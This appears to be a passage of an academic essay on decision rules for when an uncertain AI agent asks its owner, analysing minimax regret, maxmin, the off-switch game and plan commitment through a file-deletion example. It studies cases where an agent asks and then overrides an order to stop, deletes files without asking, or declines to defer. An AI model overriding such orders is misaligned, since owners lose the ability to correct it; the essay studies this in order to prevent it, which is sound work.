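The file-tidying agent can get evidence beyond its instructions by asking the owner, but a question takes up her time and her answer may be wrong. If *c* is the value lost by asking, in the same units as the other values, and ε is still 0.1, Ask in case A is worth 9 − *c* under Space and −1 − *c* under Records. A deference rule is a criterion for when asking is better than deciding alone.

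### Asking whenever the candidates disagree

The simplest rule is to ask unless one option is best under every candidate objective. The agent compares options only under the same objective, so it needs no common unit of value and no probabilities. Under this rule, it asks in all three cases of the file store.

If the agent has more than two options, it also has to decide which ones to show the owner. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes two ways to narrow down options when several utility functions matter. One keeps every option that no other option dominates. The other keeps only options that are best under at least one of the functions. Take the earlier version of case A with Compress, worth 8 under Space and −2 under Records. No other option dominates Compress, but it isn't best under either function, so the stricter method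 drops it. The agent asks the owner under both methods, but under the stricter one, an owner who partly wants the room and partly wants the records would never hear about Compress, which might suit her.

This rule ignores how much is at stake. In case B, the agent interrupts its owner over a possible loss of 1. The agent also asks more often as the candidate set grows, because it asks whenever even one candidate disagrees with the rest. If there are 100 candidates, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of disagreeing with the rest about a given file, the agent asks about roughly 63 percent of the files.

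A cautious agent therefore needs to choose its questions. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and other routes involve moving a box or opening a door. The user has said that some features of the house may change and others must not, but has not mentioned the rest. The robot treats every unmentioned feature as forbidden until the user permits it. It finds its best safe policy with a linear program over visitation frequencies, which must be zero in any state where a forbidden feature has changed.

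The robot doesn't need to ask about many of the unmentioned features. Zhang and colleagues call a feature relevant if the robot's best policy would change that feature under at least one possible set of answers. In their example, one of the boxes and one of the doors are irrelevant, because the robot would leave them alone whatever the user permitted. Each of the four remaining features can be permitted or forbidden, which gives 16 combinations, and their algorithm avoids planning for 11 of them.

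The agent may then ask one question about a limited number of features, and it chooses those features by minimax regret. Regret here is measured against the best alternative question, not the best action. Suppose the file-tidying agent may ask about old copies or mail archives, but not both. Clearing the old copies is worth 10 if the owner allows it, and clearing the archives is worth 6. Asking about the old copies has a regret of 6 if she would allow only the archives, and asking about the archives has a regret of 10 if she would allow only the old copies. The agent therefore asks about the old copies. If she would have allowed both, this question has no regret, even though she misses out on the 6 from clearing the archives.

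Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets, and it always found a minimax-regret question. A faster heuristic, which added features to the question greedily, often did as well when the question covered few features but did worse on longer questions. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, even random questions were good. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes*, by the same three researchers, considers a robot that doesn't know of any safe policy. The robot tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe policy or proving that none exists.

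### Weighing regret against the cost of a question

Another rule is to ask only when the minimax regret, the smallest maximum regret the agent can achieve, exceeds the utility lost by asking. Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret this way: their program stops asking about rewards once it is acceptably low. A program that always asks about the reward with the widest bounds doesn't need regret to choose its next question, so it can save time by calculating regret only after every few questions.

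Let *G* again be how much better Delete is than Stop under Space, and *D* how much worse it is under Records. If the agent may not randomise, the lowest regret it can guarantee without asking is min(*G*, *D*), which is 10 in case A, 1 in case B and 10 in case C. If asking a question adds 2 to the regret, the agent asks in cases A and C but decides for itself in case B. If asking adds only 0.5, it asks in all three.

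This would be right if an answer removed all the regret. But in case B, if Space is correct, the owner wrongly says Stop one time in ten, and she loses 2 on average as a result. She loses at most 1 if the agent deletes the files without asking. To use this rule sensibly, the agent has to count the loss from her mistakes as part of the loss from asking.

### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that can let a mentor act in its place. The agent has a set of world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow each action, and a set of mentor-models, which predict what the mentor would do. It gives each model a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule. At every step, it decides whether to defer as follows:

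1. It takes the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent. The highest worst-case reward that any policy can achieve over these models is the pessimistic value.
2. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
3. It defers if the mentor's value exceeds the pessimistic value plus a random positive amount. It also defers if the pessimistic value is zero.

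Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a suitable class, the designer can set β high enough that the agent will almost certainly never be the one to make the event happen for the first time. The designer doesn't have to know which event to worry about. These results require the true world and the true mentor to be among the agent's models, and the calculations are intractable in general.

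We can apply the rule to the file store by treating Space and Records as two world-models that predict different rewards for deletion. Suppose they are equally probable and β is 95 percent, so both count. The mentor is equally likely to be one who deletes 90 percent of the time or one who stops 90 percent of the time. The agent considers only the next step, rescales values from the range −20 to 20 to the range 0 to 1, and draws the random amount uniformly between 0 and 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples. It then defers about 3 percent of the time in case A, 6 percent in case B and 9 percent in case C. Otherwise it stops in cases A and B and deletes in case C.

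These rates are low partly because the agent draws the mentor and the world separately, so it does not assume that a mentor who deletes has reason to think deletion is good. Suppose the owner says Delete almost every time the agent defers in case A. The agent becomes sure that she would delete, but the odds between Space and Records do not change, because only observations and rewards affect them. It would keep deferring about 6 percent of the time and stopping the rest of the time. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem because it sees the reward after the mentor acts. The file-tidying agent sees no reward, so it has to treat the owner's answer as evidence of what she wants.

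### The off-switch game with one prior

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the human's choice as evidence about her objective. A robot can take an action worth *U* to her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot is designed to do what is best for her, but it has only a probability distribution over *U*.

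Let π(*U*) be the probability that she lets the robot proceed when the action is worth *U* to her. Waiting is then worth E[π(*U*)*U*]. Without waiting, the robot can get E[*U*] by acting or 0 by switching itself off. The advantage of waiting is therefore

$$\Delta=E[\pi(U)U]-\max\{E[U],0\}=\min\big\{E[-U(1-\pi(U))],\ E[U\pi(U)]\big\}$$

The first term inside the minimum compares waiting with acting at once, and the second compares it with switching off.

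If the human never makes a mistake, she blocks exactly the actions with negative *U*. The first term is then the expected harm she prevents, and the second is the expected benefit of the actions she allows. Neither can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. If it thinks *U* could be positive or negative, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best. In case A, with equal probabilities for Space and Records, waiting for an infallible owner is worth 5 more than either alternative.

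The theorem depends on the human's choice being related to *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would lead to either acting or switching off by chance, so it could not be worth more than the better of the two. The theorem also depends on the robot being uncertain about *U*. A robot that knows *U* is 10 gets 10 by acting, but only 9 on average by waiting for a human who wrongly stops it one time in ten. (The paper prints the two formulas for a robot that knows *U* with their conditions swapped.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows it should drive there safely and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it.

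If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(\text{correction})$$

Here π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value to her rises. A correction occurs when she overrides what the robot would have chosen alone. If the robot expects the action to be worth 5, waiting for an infallible human is worth about 0.4 more than acting when the standard deviation is 5, and about 2.0 more when it is 10.

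For the file store, let *p* again be the probability of Space. With an error rate of 0.1 and no penalty for asking, each of the robot's three choices corresponds to a range of *p*.

| Case | Stop without asking | Ask | Delete without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *p* below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.90 | *p* above 0.90 |
| B | *p* below 0.006 | 0.006 to 0.31 | *p* above 0.31 |
| C | *p* below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.78 | *p* above 0.78 |

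A designer could keep the agent asking by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many possible actions. Suppose that in case A the evidence justifies a *p* of 0.95 but the designer fixes it at 0.5. The agent then asks, which is worth 8.5 on average, when deleting the files would have been worth 9. The loss on one file is small, but an agent that asks about every file gets little tidying done.

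### The off-switch game with a set of objectives

If the owner never makes a mistake and asking does not itself reduce value, the theorem holds without a prior. Ask then gives the best available value under every candidate objective, so its regret is zero. In cases A and B, Ask and Stop both have a lowest value of 0, so maxmin allows either. But Ask weakly dominates Stop, so an agent that first discards weakly dominated options will ask.

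When the owner makes mistakes, asking has a regret of *c* + ε*G* under Space, where her mistake is to say Stop. Under Records, where her mistake is to say Delete, the regret is *c* + ε*D*. Without asking or randomising, the agent can guarantee a regret of min(*G*, *D*). Minimax regret therefore selects Ask if

$$c+\varepsilon\max(G,D)<\min(G,D)$$

The table gives the results for free questions and an error rate of 0.1.

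| Case | Value of Ask (Space, Records) | Maxmin | Largest regret of Ask | Smallest largest regret without asking | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, −1) | Stop | 1 | 10 | Ask |
| B | (18, −0.1) | Stop | 2 | 1 | Delete |
| C | (7.5, −1) | Ask | 2.5 | 10 | Ask |

Maxmin picks Stop in cases A and B because the owner might want the files kept and say Delete by mistake. Making her more reliable doesn't help unless she is perfect. If she were wrong only once in a thousand questions, the lowest value of Ask in case A would be −0.01, which is still below Stop's 0. A maxmin agent will therefore never consult a fallible human when another option is worth 0 under every objective and asking might make her worse off. In case C, neither Delete nor Stop is safe, so the agent asks.

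Maxmin over a set of priors is less rigid. In case A, the expected value of Ask is 10*p* − 1. With the earlier range of 0.3 to 0.6, the lowest expected value is 2 for Ask, −4 for Delete and 0 for Stop, so the agent asks. It would also ask with any range whose lowest value was between 0.1 and 0.9. The designer only has to justify ruling out probabilities below 0.1, at which the owner almost certainly wants the files kept.

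In case B, an agent using minimax regret deletes without asking, because deletion risks a loss of 1 and a mistaken Stop risks a loss of 20. If the gain were 1 and the harm 20, it would stop without asking. When questions are free, the agent asks only if the owner's error rate is below the ratio of the smaller stake to the larger, which in case B is 5 percent.

The agent can get a more reliable answer by asking more than once. If the owner's mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. The largest regret of asking then falls to 0.56 in case B, so the agent asks if each question costs less than about 0.15. Repetition corrects accidental slips, but it won't help if the owner has misunderstood the question.

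The choice in case B also depends on assuming that the human errs equally often whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use the Boltzmann model of a fallible human, in which larger mistakes are rarer. Suppose she errs 10 percent of the time when the options differ by 10, as in case A. Under this model, she then errs about 1.2 percent of the time when Delete is better by 20 and about 45 percent of the time when Stop is better by 1. The regret of asking in case B is 0.24 under Space and 0.45 under Records. Both are below 1, so minimax regret now selects Ask. A designer should therefore find out how an owner's mistakes vary with the stakes before relying on an average error rate.

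Adding a compromise option also makes the agent less willing to ask. In case A, an agent using minimax regret asks if asking itself lowers the payoff by less than 9. If the agent can also compress the files, it can guarantee a regret of at most 2 without asking, so it asks only if asking itself lowers the payoff by less than 1 (assuming that the owner still answers only Delete or Stop).

### Asking some of the time

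If the agent may randomise in case B, it can combine Delete with Ask. Let *q* be the probability of deleting outright. The regret is 2(1 − *q*) under Space and *q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) under Records. The larger of the two is lowest when they are equal, at *q* = 19/29, so the agent deletes outright about 66 percent of the time and asks otherwise. Its largest regret is then 0.69, compared with 1 for always deleting and 0.95 for the best mixture of Delete and Stop. In case C, the agent deletes outright about 13 percent of the time and asks otherwise, which reduces its largest regret from 2.5 to 2.2. In case A, it always asks.

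Randomising also changes how much the agent will pay for an answer. In general, it asks at least some of the time if

$$c<(1-2\varepsilon)\,\frac{GD}{G+D}$$

The fraction on the right is the regret the agent can guarantee by mixing Delete and Stop. The table shows, for each rule, the cost below which the agent asks when the error rate is 0.1.

| Case | Maxmin, no randomising | Minimax regret, no randomising | Minimax regret, randomising |
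|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never asks | 9 | 4 |
| B | Never asks | Never asks | 0.76 |
| C | 9 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Asking is worth less to the agent in case A when it can randomise, because it no longer needs the owner's mistakes as a way to hedge between the objectives. If it cannot randomise, minimax regret would have it ask even an owner who was wrong 90 percent of the time. Following her answers would give an expected regret of 9 under either objective, while the best it can guarantee by choosing alone is 10. If it could toss a coin, its expected regret would be 5 without asking, so it would ask her only if she was right more than half the time.

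The mixture in case B is an awkward way to keep the owner in control, because whether she gets a say about a file depends on chance, and two thirds of the time the file is gone before she hears about it.

### How often each rule asks

The three cases were chosen to make the rules disagree, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent would ask in ordinary use. For a rough comparison, suppose the agent tidies many files whose gains and harms are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 20. Stop is always worth 0, the owner is wrong 10 percent of the time, and each question subtracts 1 from the value obtained. The agent does not randomise between options, and for Cohen and Hutter's rule it has the same models and scale as before.

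| Rule | Share of files it asks about |
|---|---|
| Ask unless one option is best under every candidate | 100% |
| Ask if the guaranteed regret exceeds the cost of a question | 90% |
| Minimax regret, counting the owner's mistakes | 80% |
| Cohen and Hutter's rule | 3% |
| Maxmin | 0% |

How often an agent asks under Cohen and Hutter's rule does not depend on the penalty for asking, but it depends heavily on the scale of the rewards and of the random amount. The rates under the other rules depend on the distribution of stakes. If most files resembled case B, an agent using minimax regret would almost never ask.

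The rules at both ends of the table work poorly. If the agent asks about every disputed file, the owner might as well tidy the store herself, and if it never asks, it leaves all of these files alone. Minimax regret does better because it skips questions that can do little good, but it still asks about four files in five, which is a lot. Grouping similar files into one question would help more than changing the rule.

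### When the owner cannot compare the options

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models where the agent's beliefs come from, which the off-switch game leaves out. In a signalling game, one player knows something that the other does not and sends a message about it. Here the human knows her own utility function, and her message is a set of choices between pairs of options. The agent learns from these choices, then acts, does nothing, or defers to her. If it defers, she chooses between its proposal and the status quo, and may choose wrongly.

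| Human | Agent certain of her utility | Agent uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | Deferring ties with the agent's best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Sometimes wrong | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected value is at least as high as the alternatives' |

These results match the original game, except that the agent's uncertainty now comes from learning. If the agent is penalised for sending messages, it never defers when it is certain, even to a human who is never wrong. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who wants to keep her off switch should not penalise the agent for contacting her.

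In another experiment, an agent received 30 noisy preferences from each of 1,000 simulated utility functions. An agent that learned only a single best estimate of the utility function never deferred to the human. Agents that kept an approximate distribution over utility functions sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made little difference.

Benavoli and colleagues interpret an agent that does not defer as one that disables its off switch. This interpretation is too strong for the file store, where an agent that deletes without asking in case B might still obey an order to stop. The guarantees also assume that the human and the agent have the same beliefs about the world, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* acknowledges that the guarantees can fail when those beliefs differ.

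So far, the owner has had one objective, which the agent does not know. But she might want both the room and the records. In case A, Delete would then be better for her in one respect and worse in the other. She may be unable to say which matters more, but the agent's questions require her to choose.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models a forced choice of this kind. The owner gives one objective a weight *w* and the other 1 − *w*, and picks the option with the higher weighted value, but her weight varies a little each time she chooses. Suppose the weight on Space averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In case A, she chooses Delete whenever the weight is above 0.5, so if the agent asked her about the same file many times, she would say Delete about 69 percent of the time and Stop the rest.

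An agent that assumes she has one fixed objective will conclude that she slightly prefers Delete and makes a mistake 31 percent of the time. In the general formula, let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be how much better option *x* is than option *y* under each objective. Let *t* be the average weight on the first objective and τ the standard deviation of the weight. If τ is small, the probability that she picks *x* is approximately

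$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1+(1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1-d_2|}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This resembles the usual model of a human who makes random errors, but the amount of noise depends on how far the objectives disagree. If deleting a duplicate is worth 3 under both objectives, the denominator is zero and she always gives the same answer. Her answers also become consistent if one objective has much more at stake. In case B, she would say Delete nearly every time.

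An agent that thinks its owner is unreliable has less reason to ask her. Suppose deleting a file has a possible gain of 20 and a possible harm of 5. If the owner's error rate is 0.1, asking has a largest regret of 2, so minimax regret selects Ask. If the error rate is 0.31, the largest regret of asking rises to 6.2, which exceeds the harm of 5, so the agent deletes the file without asking. But if the owner wants both things, the 31 percent of her earlier answers that the agent counts as errors were not mistakes, because the questions had no settled answer. If the agent were also certain of her average weights, the signalling-game result would imply that it should never defer to her.

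*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes letting people say that they cannot compare two options, so that the agent does not mistake their indecision for error. The paper proves that if the human can do this and is otherwise rational, no alternative dominates deferring to her. The preference data used to train language models has the problem this proposal addresses, because annotators usually have to pick one of two answers.

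This is weaker than the original theorem, because an option can be undominated without being the one the agent should choose. In the paper's model, the human keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better under all her utility functions. If the owner wants both room and records in case A, deferring therefore leads to Stop, with values of 0 and 0. Delete has values of 10 and −10. Neither option dominates the other, so the agent is undecided and, according to the paper, takes no action. Inaction does little damage in case A, but in case C the full disk halts the system.

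## Whether the agent obeys once the human has answered

So far, Ask has meant asking the owner and then doing what she says, which assumes that the agent obeys. But once the agent has heard her answer, it can usually still choose between deleting the files and stopping. To test whether it obeys, we have to let it apply its decision rule again at that point.

### Asking for an order and overriding it

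In case C, where the disk is full, both maxmin and minimax regret select Ask. Suppose the owner answers Stop. She is wrong one time in ten, so her answer rules out neither objective. The candidate set has no probabilities attached that the answer could change, so the agent faces the same set as before. Maxmin now selects Delete (a lowest value of −10 against −15), and so does minimax regret (a largest regret of 10 against 25).

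The agent would also delete the files if she answered Delete, so her answer does not affect what it does. If it may randomise, it deletes after a Stop with probability 3/7 under maxmin and 5/7 under minimax regret. Her order still has no effect, because the agent would have chosen the same probabilities without asking her.

To see why the agent changes its mind, compare the four plans it could have made before asking.

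| Plan in case C | Value (Space, Records) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Do what she says | (7.5, −1) | 2.5 |
| Delete whatever she says | (10, −10) | 10 |
| Stop whatever she says | (−15, 0) | 25 |
| Do the opposite of what she says | (−12.5, −9) | 22.5 |

Doing what she says is the best plan under both rules. Under Space, this plan halts the system only if she makes a mistake, so the loss of 15 is multiplied by one tenth. Once she has said Stop, the agent counts the loss in full and no longer considers that an owner who wanted the files gone would rarely say Stop.

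Decision theorists call it dynamic inconsistency when a plan that was best beforehand stops being best as information arrives. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) notes that models of ambiguity typically have this defect.

In cases A and B, an order to stop also leaves the bare set unchanged. A maxmin agent stops in both cases. Under minimax regret, stopping and continuing tie in case A, and the agent disobeys the order in case B. Neither agent would have asked the owner in case B, so she gives the order unprompted, perhaps because she notices her files disappearing. The maxmin agent's stopping shows little obedience, since it would also have stopped if she had told it to delete.

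### When free information is worth having

A Bayesian agent does not have this problem. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off in expectation. If *E* stands for the possible answers to a question, then

$$\sum_E \Pr(E)\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb E[w(a)\mid E]\ \ge\ \max_{a}\,\mathbb E[w(a)]$$

On the left, the agent chooses the best option for each answer, while on the right it chooses one option without hearing the answer. It could choose that same option after every answer, so the left side cannot be smaller. In case C, if the probability of Space is one half, choosing at once is worth 0, the value of Delete. If the agent asks first, each answer has probability one half. It expects −1.5 from stopping after a Stop and 8 from deleting after a Delete, which averages 3.25.

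The same reasoning shows that a Bayesian agent that has a reason to ask will also obey. The plans "do what she says" and "delete no matter what she says" differ only if she says Stop. If the agent expects a better result from the first plan, it must expect a better result from stopping than from deleting once she has said Stop. With a set of priors, this step fails because the worst prior for one plan need not be the worst prior for the other.

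*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) describes a choice between two bets that shows how information can do harm. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green. The agent's priors put the probability of drawing blue anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2. One bet pays 1 if the ball drawn is blue or green, and the other pays 1 if it is red or green. The blue-or-green bet wins with probability 2/3 under every prior, while the red-or-green bet's probability of winning could be as low as 1/2, so maxmin selects blue-or-green.

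Now suppose the agent learns whether the ball is green before it chooses. If the ball is green, both bets win. If it isn't, the probability of blue may be as low as 1/3 and that of red as low as 2/5, so the agent prefers the red-or-green bet. Free information has therefore reduced its guaranteed chance of winning, as judged beforehand, from 2/3 to 1/2. An agent that foresaw this would pay up to a sixth of the prize to avoid being told.

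Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, trace this worry to Good, who credited it to Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld, and cite a detailed discussion by Bradley and Steele (2016). Many decision rules for sets of probabilities violate the independence axiom and therefore allow counterexamples to the theorem, but others keep the axiom and may preserve a weaker version of the theorem.

Ahmed and Salow give another counterexample that affects even an agent with a single prior. You look at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions, and you can judge its position only to within one step. If the hand points at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. So looking always makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" seem twice as likely as the right one. If a bet on either answer costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, you should decline both bets before looking, but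 after looking you would buy the losing one. The example relies on a disputed view of perception, on which you cannot tell exactly what evidence you have received. If that view is right, an agent that can only roughly make out its owner's words could have a similar problem.

### Neth's two objections

Neth (2025) applies doubts of this kind to the off-switch game in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. He first objects that the robot may not value learning. A designer might deliberately build a robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes or uses a set of probabilities, and Good's theorem does not apply to such a robot.

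Even an expected-utility maximiser may not value learning if it isn't certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and physical machines break down. Neth argues that any positive probability of failing to update correctly creates some situation in which the robot should refuse free information. The argument shows that such situations exist but gives little indication of how common they are.

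His second objection is that the robot may not learn what the human prefers. Rob, an assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be any number from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε. This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent, and Rob then books without asking.

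Rob satisfies all the assumptions of Good's theorem, so he still values information. According to Neth, deferring differs from learning because Rob cannot ignore the answer. If Alice errs 2 percent of the time, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob books the hotel whatever she says. Depending on how the designer sets up the game, Rob either refuses to ask or asks and ignores the answer.

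Case B has the same structure. If the probability of Space is one half, deleting at once is worth 9.5 and following the owner's answer is worth 8.95. If she says Stop anyway, the probability of Space falls to 0.1, but deleting is still worth 20 × 0.1 − 0.9 = 1.1, so a Bayesian agent overrides her.

Neth accepts that Rob's decision to book is rational given his prior, but this is comforting only if the prior is reasonable. The off-switch game appealed to designers because they would not need to specify the human's objective correctly. If the robot's willingness to defer depends on its prior over objectives, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

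### Obedience with a range of priors

The agent in case C overrides its owner because her answer cannot alter a bare set, but it could alter a range of priors. Suppose the agent can justify putting the probability of Space anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and updates each prior in that range. Stop is nine times as likely under Records as under Space, so the order divides the odds on Space by nine. The probability of Space then lies between 0.027 and 0.308.

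In case C, the lowest expected value is then −9.5 for Delete and −4.6 for Stop, so a maxmin agent obeys. Minimax regret applied to a set of priors chooses the option whose largest expected regret is smallest. In case C, the largest expected regret is 9.7 for Delete and 7.7 for Stop, so a minimax-regret agent obeys too. In case B, however, it is 0.97 for Delete and 6.2 for Stop, so a minimax-regret agent deletes the files.

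The table shows what each agent does after one order to stop.

| Case | Maxmin, bare set | Minimax regret, bare set | Maxmin, 0.2 to 0.8 | Minimax regret, 0.2 to 0.8 | Bayesian, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop | Tie | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| B | Stop | Delete | Stop | Delete | Delete |
| C | Delete | Delete | Stop | Stop | Stop |

After an answer of Delete, every agent in the last three columns deletes in all three cases.

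These improvements depend on leaving out extreme priors. If the range in case C is 0.1 to 0.9, an agent using minimax regret asks and then overrides a Stop, because the largest expected regret is 12.5 for Stop and 9.9 for Delete. When the range is centred on one half, the agent obeys under minimax regret if the range lies within about 0.15 to 0.85, and under maxmin if it lies within about 0.06 to 0.94.

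Repeating the order also helps. If the owner's mistakes are independent, a second Stop lowers the range in case B to between 0.003 and 0.047, and an agent using minimax regret now obeys, though only narrowly (0.94 against 1.00). With a bare set, repeating the order never changes the agent's choice.

### Committing to a plan

If doing what the human says is the best plan before the agent asks, the designer could make the agent keep to that plan. Ahmed and Salow defend a principle that supports this, Conditionality, on which a rational agent makes its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. A mechanism that carries out a different action for each answer is enough, so the agent doesn't need to learn the answer and reconsider.

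Some conditional plans do the same thing whatever the answer is, so allowing conditional plans only adds to the agent's choices. An agent that maximises any fixed measure of value, including the lowest value across a set, cannot do worse with these extra choices. Minimax regret needs a further check because extra choices can increase regret, but in the file store no conditional plan raises the best achievable value under either objective.

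*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) also values information for a maxmin agent through a rule that assigns an action to each signal. It proves that, on its measure of the amount of information, the marginal value of information never increases with the amount. The file store shows a similar pattern in case C, where committing to follow one answer raises the guaranteed value from −10 to −1, and following the majority of three answers raises it only a further 0.72, to −0.28.

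Commitment makes the agent obey in case C. But in case B, the plan that minimises the largest regret is to delete the files whatever the owner says, so an agent that commits to that plan will override her more reliably than before.

It is also unclear why an agent should keep a plan it no longer likes. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, raises this problem while arguing that perfectly rational agents never have ranges of probabilities. He imagines two bets on a proposition *H*, offered one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 otherwise, and Bet B wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 otherwise. Accepting both guarantees a $5 profit. Suppose an agent's probability for *H* ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The lowest expected value is −$5 for Bet A and −$7.50 for Bet B, so a maxmin agent that considers each bet separately rejects both and misses the guaranteed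 $5.

A defender of ranges could say that an agent who rejects Bet A should plan to accept Bet B and then follow that plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B has the same consequences for her whether she has just rejected Bet A or was never offered it. He concludes that her earlier plan cannot give her a reason to choose differently. By the same argument, once the owner has said Stop in case C, the agent's earlier plan to obey gives it no reason to stop.

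A maxmin agent can avoid the loss in the betting example by thinking ahead. Once it has accepted Bet A, it will also accept Bet B, because Bet A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5, while both bets together guarantee $5. Knowing this, it accepts Bet A. But thinking ahead does not make the agent obey in case C. It foresees that it will delete the files whatever the owner says, so if asking has any disadvantage, it deletes them without asking.

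Defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reply more directly. They hold that rationality can require people to keep a plan even when another action would serve their desires better at the time, because people who keep their plans do better overall. Elga finds Michael Bratman's objection more persuasive. It resembles the charge that some moralists worship rules for their own sake.

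This dispute matters less for a machine than for Sally. Before the owner speaks, the designer decides how the agent will respond. At that point, obeying is still the best plan in case C by the agent's own rule, so the designer does not later have to give the agent a reason to comply. However, a rigid plan cannot account for anything the designer failed to foresee, such as a message from the owner that the Stop was a typing error.

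A weaker commitment would let the agent abandon its plan only if doing so were better under every prior. Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, studies traders whose preferences require this kind of agreement among priors, and finds that prior-by-prior updating keeps their plans consistent. In case C, the agent would obey because stopping is always better under Records. In case B, the agent plans to delete, which is always better under Space, so it would delete even if ordered to stop.

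Agents that don't keep their plans are also open to manipulation. Cheng (2020), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, considers a persuader who sends deliberately ambiguous messages to a receiver, where both use maxmin. Earlier work had found that ambiguity could give the persuader an extra advantage. Cheng shows that this advantage comes entirely from the receiver's dynamic inconsistency.

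Under minimax regret, an agent can abandon its plan even when it learns nothing new. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) gives the example of a student with an exam in two days. Each day of play is worth 4 to her. If the exam is hard, studying on both days is worth 10 and never studying loses her 6. Her largest regret is 6 if she plays today and studies tomorrow, and 8 if she studies on both days or plays on both. She therefore plays today and plans to study tomorrow. The next day, if she compares only the options she has left, her largest regret is 4 for studying and 2 for playing, so she plays again.

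She would keep her plan if she still measured regret against studying on both days, an option she has now lost. Halpern and Leung prove that keeping lost options in the comparison prevents such reversals when no new information arrives. When new information arrives, keeping them is necessary in general but no longer sufficient. Keeping lost options makes no difference in case C, because asking leaves both Delete and Stop available.

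### Letting the answer count for more

Another remedy is to change how the agent learns from an order. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors that gave the observed answer the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. If the range was 0.2 to 0.8, an order to stop leaves only the prior of 0.2, which Bayes' rule lowers to 0.027. An agent using either maxmin or minimax regret then stops in all three cases. Zierhut finds that this method prevents new information from creating new uncertainty but, unlike prior-by-prior updating, does not guarantee consistent plans for the traders in his model.

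Maximum-likelihood updating can make an agent trust an answer far too much. If the agent starts by admitting every probability from 0 to 1, one Stop leaves only the prior that gives Space a probability of 0, and this would happen even if the owner were wrong 49 percent of the time. An accidental Delete is worse than an accidental Stop. If she says Delete first, the agent becomes certain of Space, and if it updates one answer at a time, no later order to stop can change that belief.

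Halpern and Leung propose a gentler method, likelihood updating, which gives each prior a weight and lowers the weights of priors that predicted the observation badly. They illustrate the need for it with a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.25 and 0.75. After 100 flips, prior-by-prior updating still gives the same range for the next flip, whatever the results were.

For the bare set in the file store, we can treat each objective as a prior that puts all its probability on that objective, with a starting weight of 1. After a Stop, Records keeps its weight of 1 and the weight of Space falls to 1/9. The agent multiplies each option's regret under an objective by that objective's weight, then chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. In case C, the largest weighted regret is 10 for Delete and 25/9 (about 2.8) for Stop, so the agent obeys.

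| Method, starting from a bare set or every prior | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior, maxmin | Stop | Stop | Delete |
| Prior-by-prior, minimax regret | Tie | Delete | Delete |
| Maximum-likelihood, either rule | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Likelihood weights, minimax regret | Stop | Delete | Stop |

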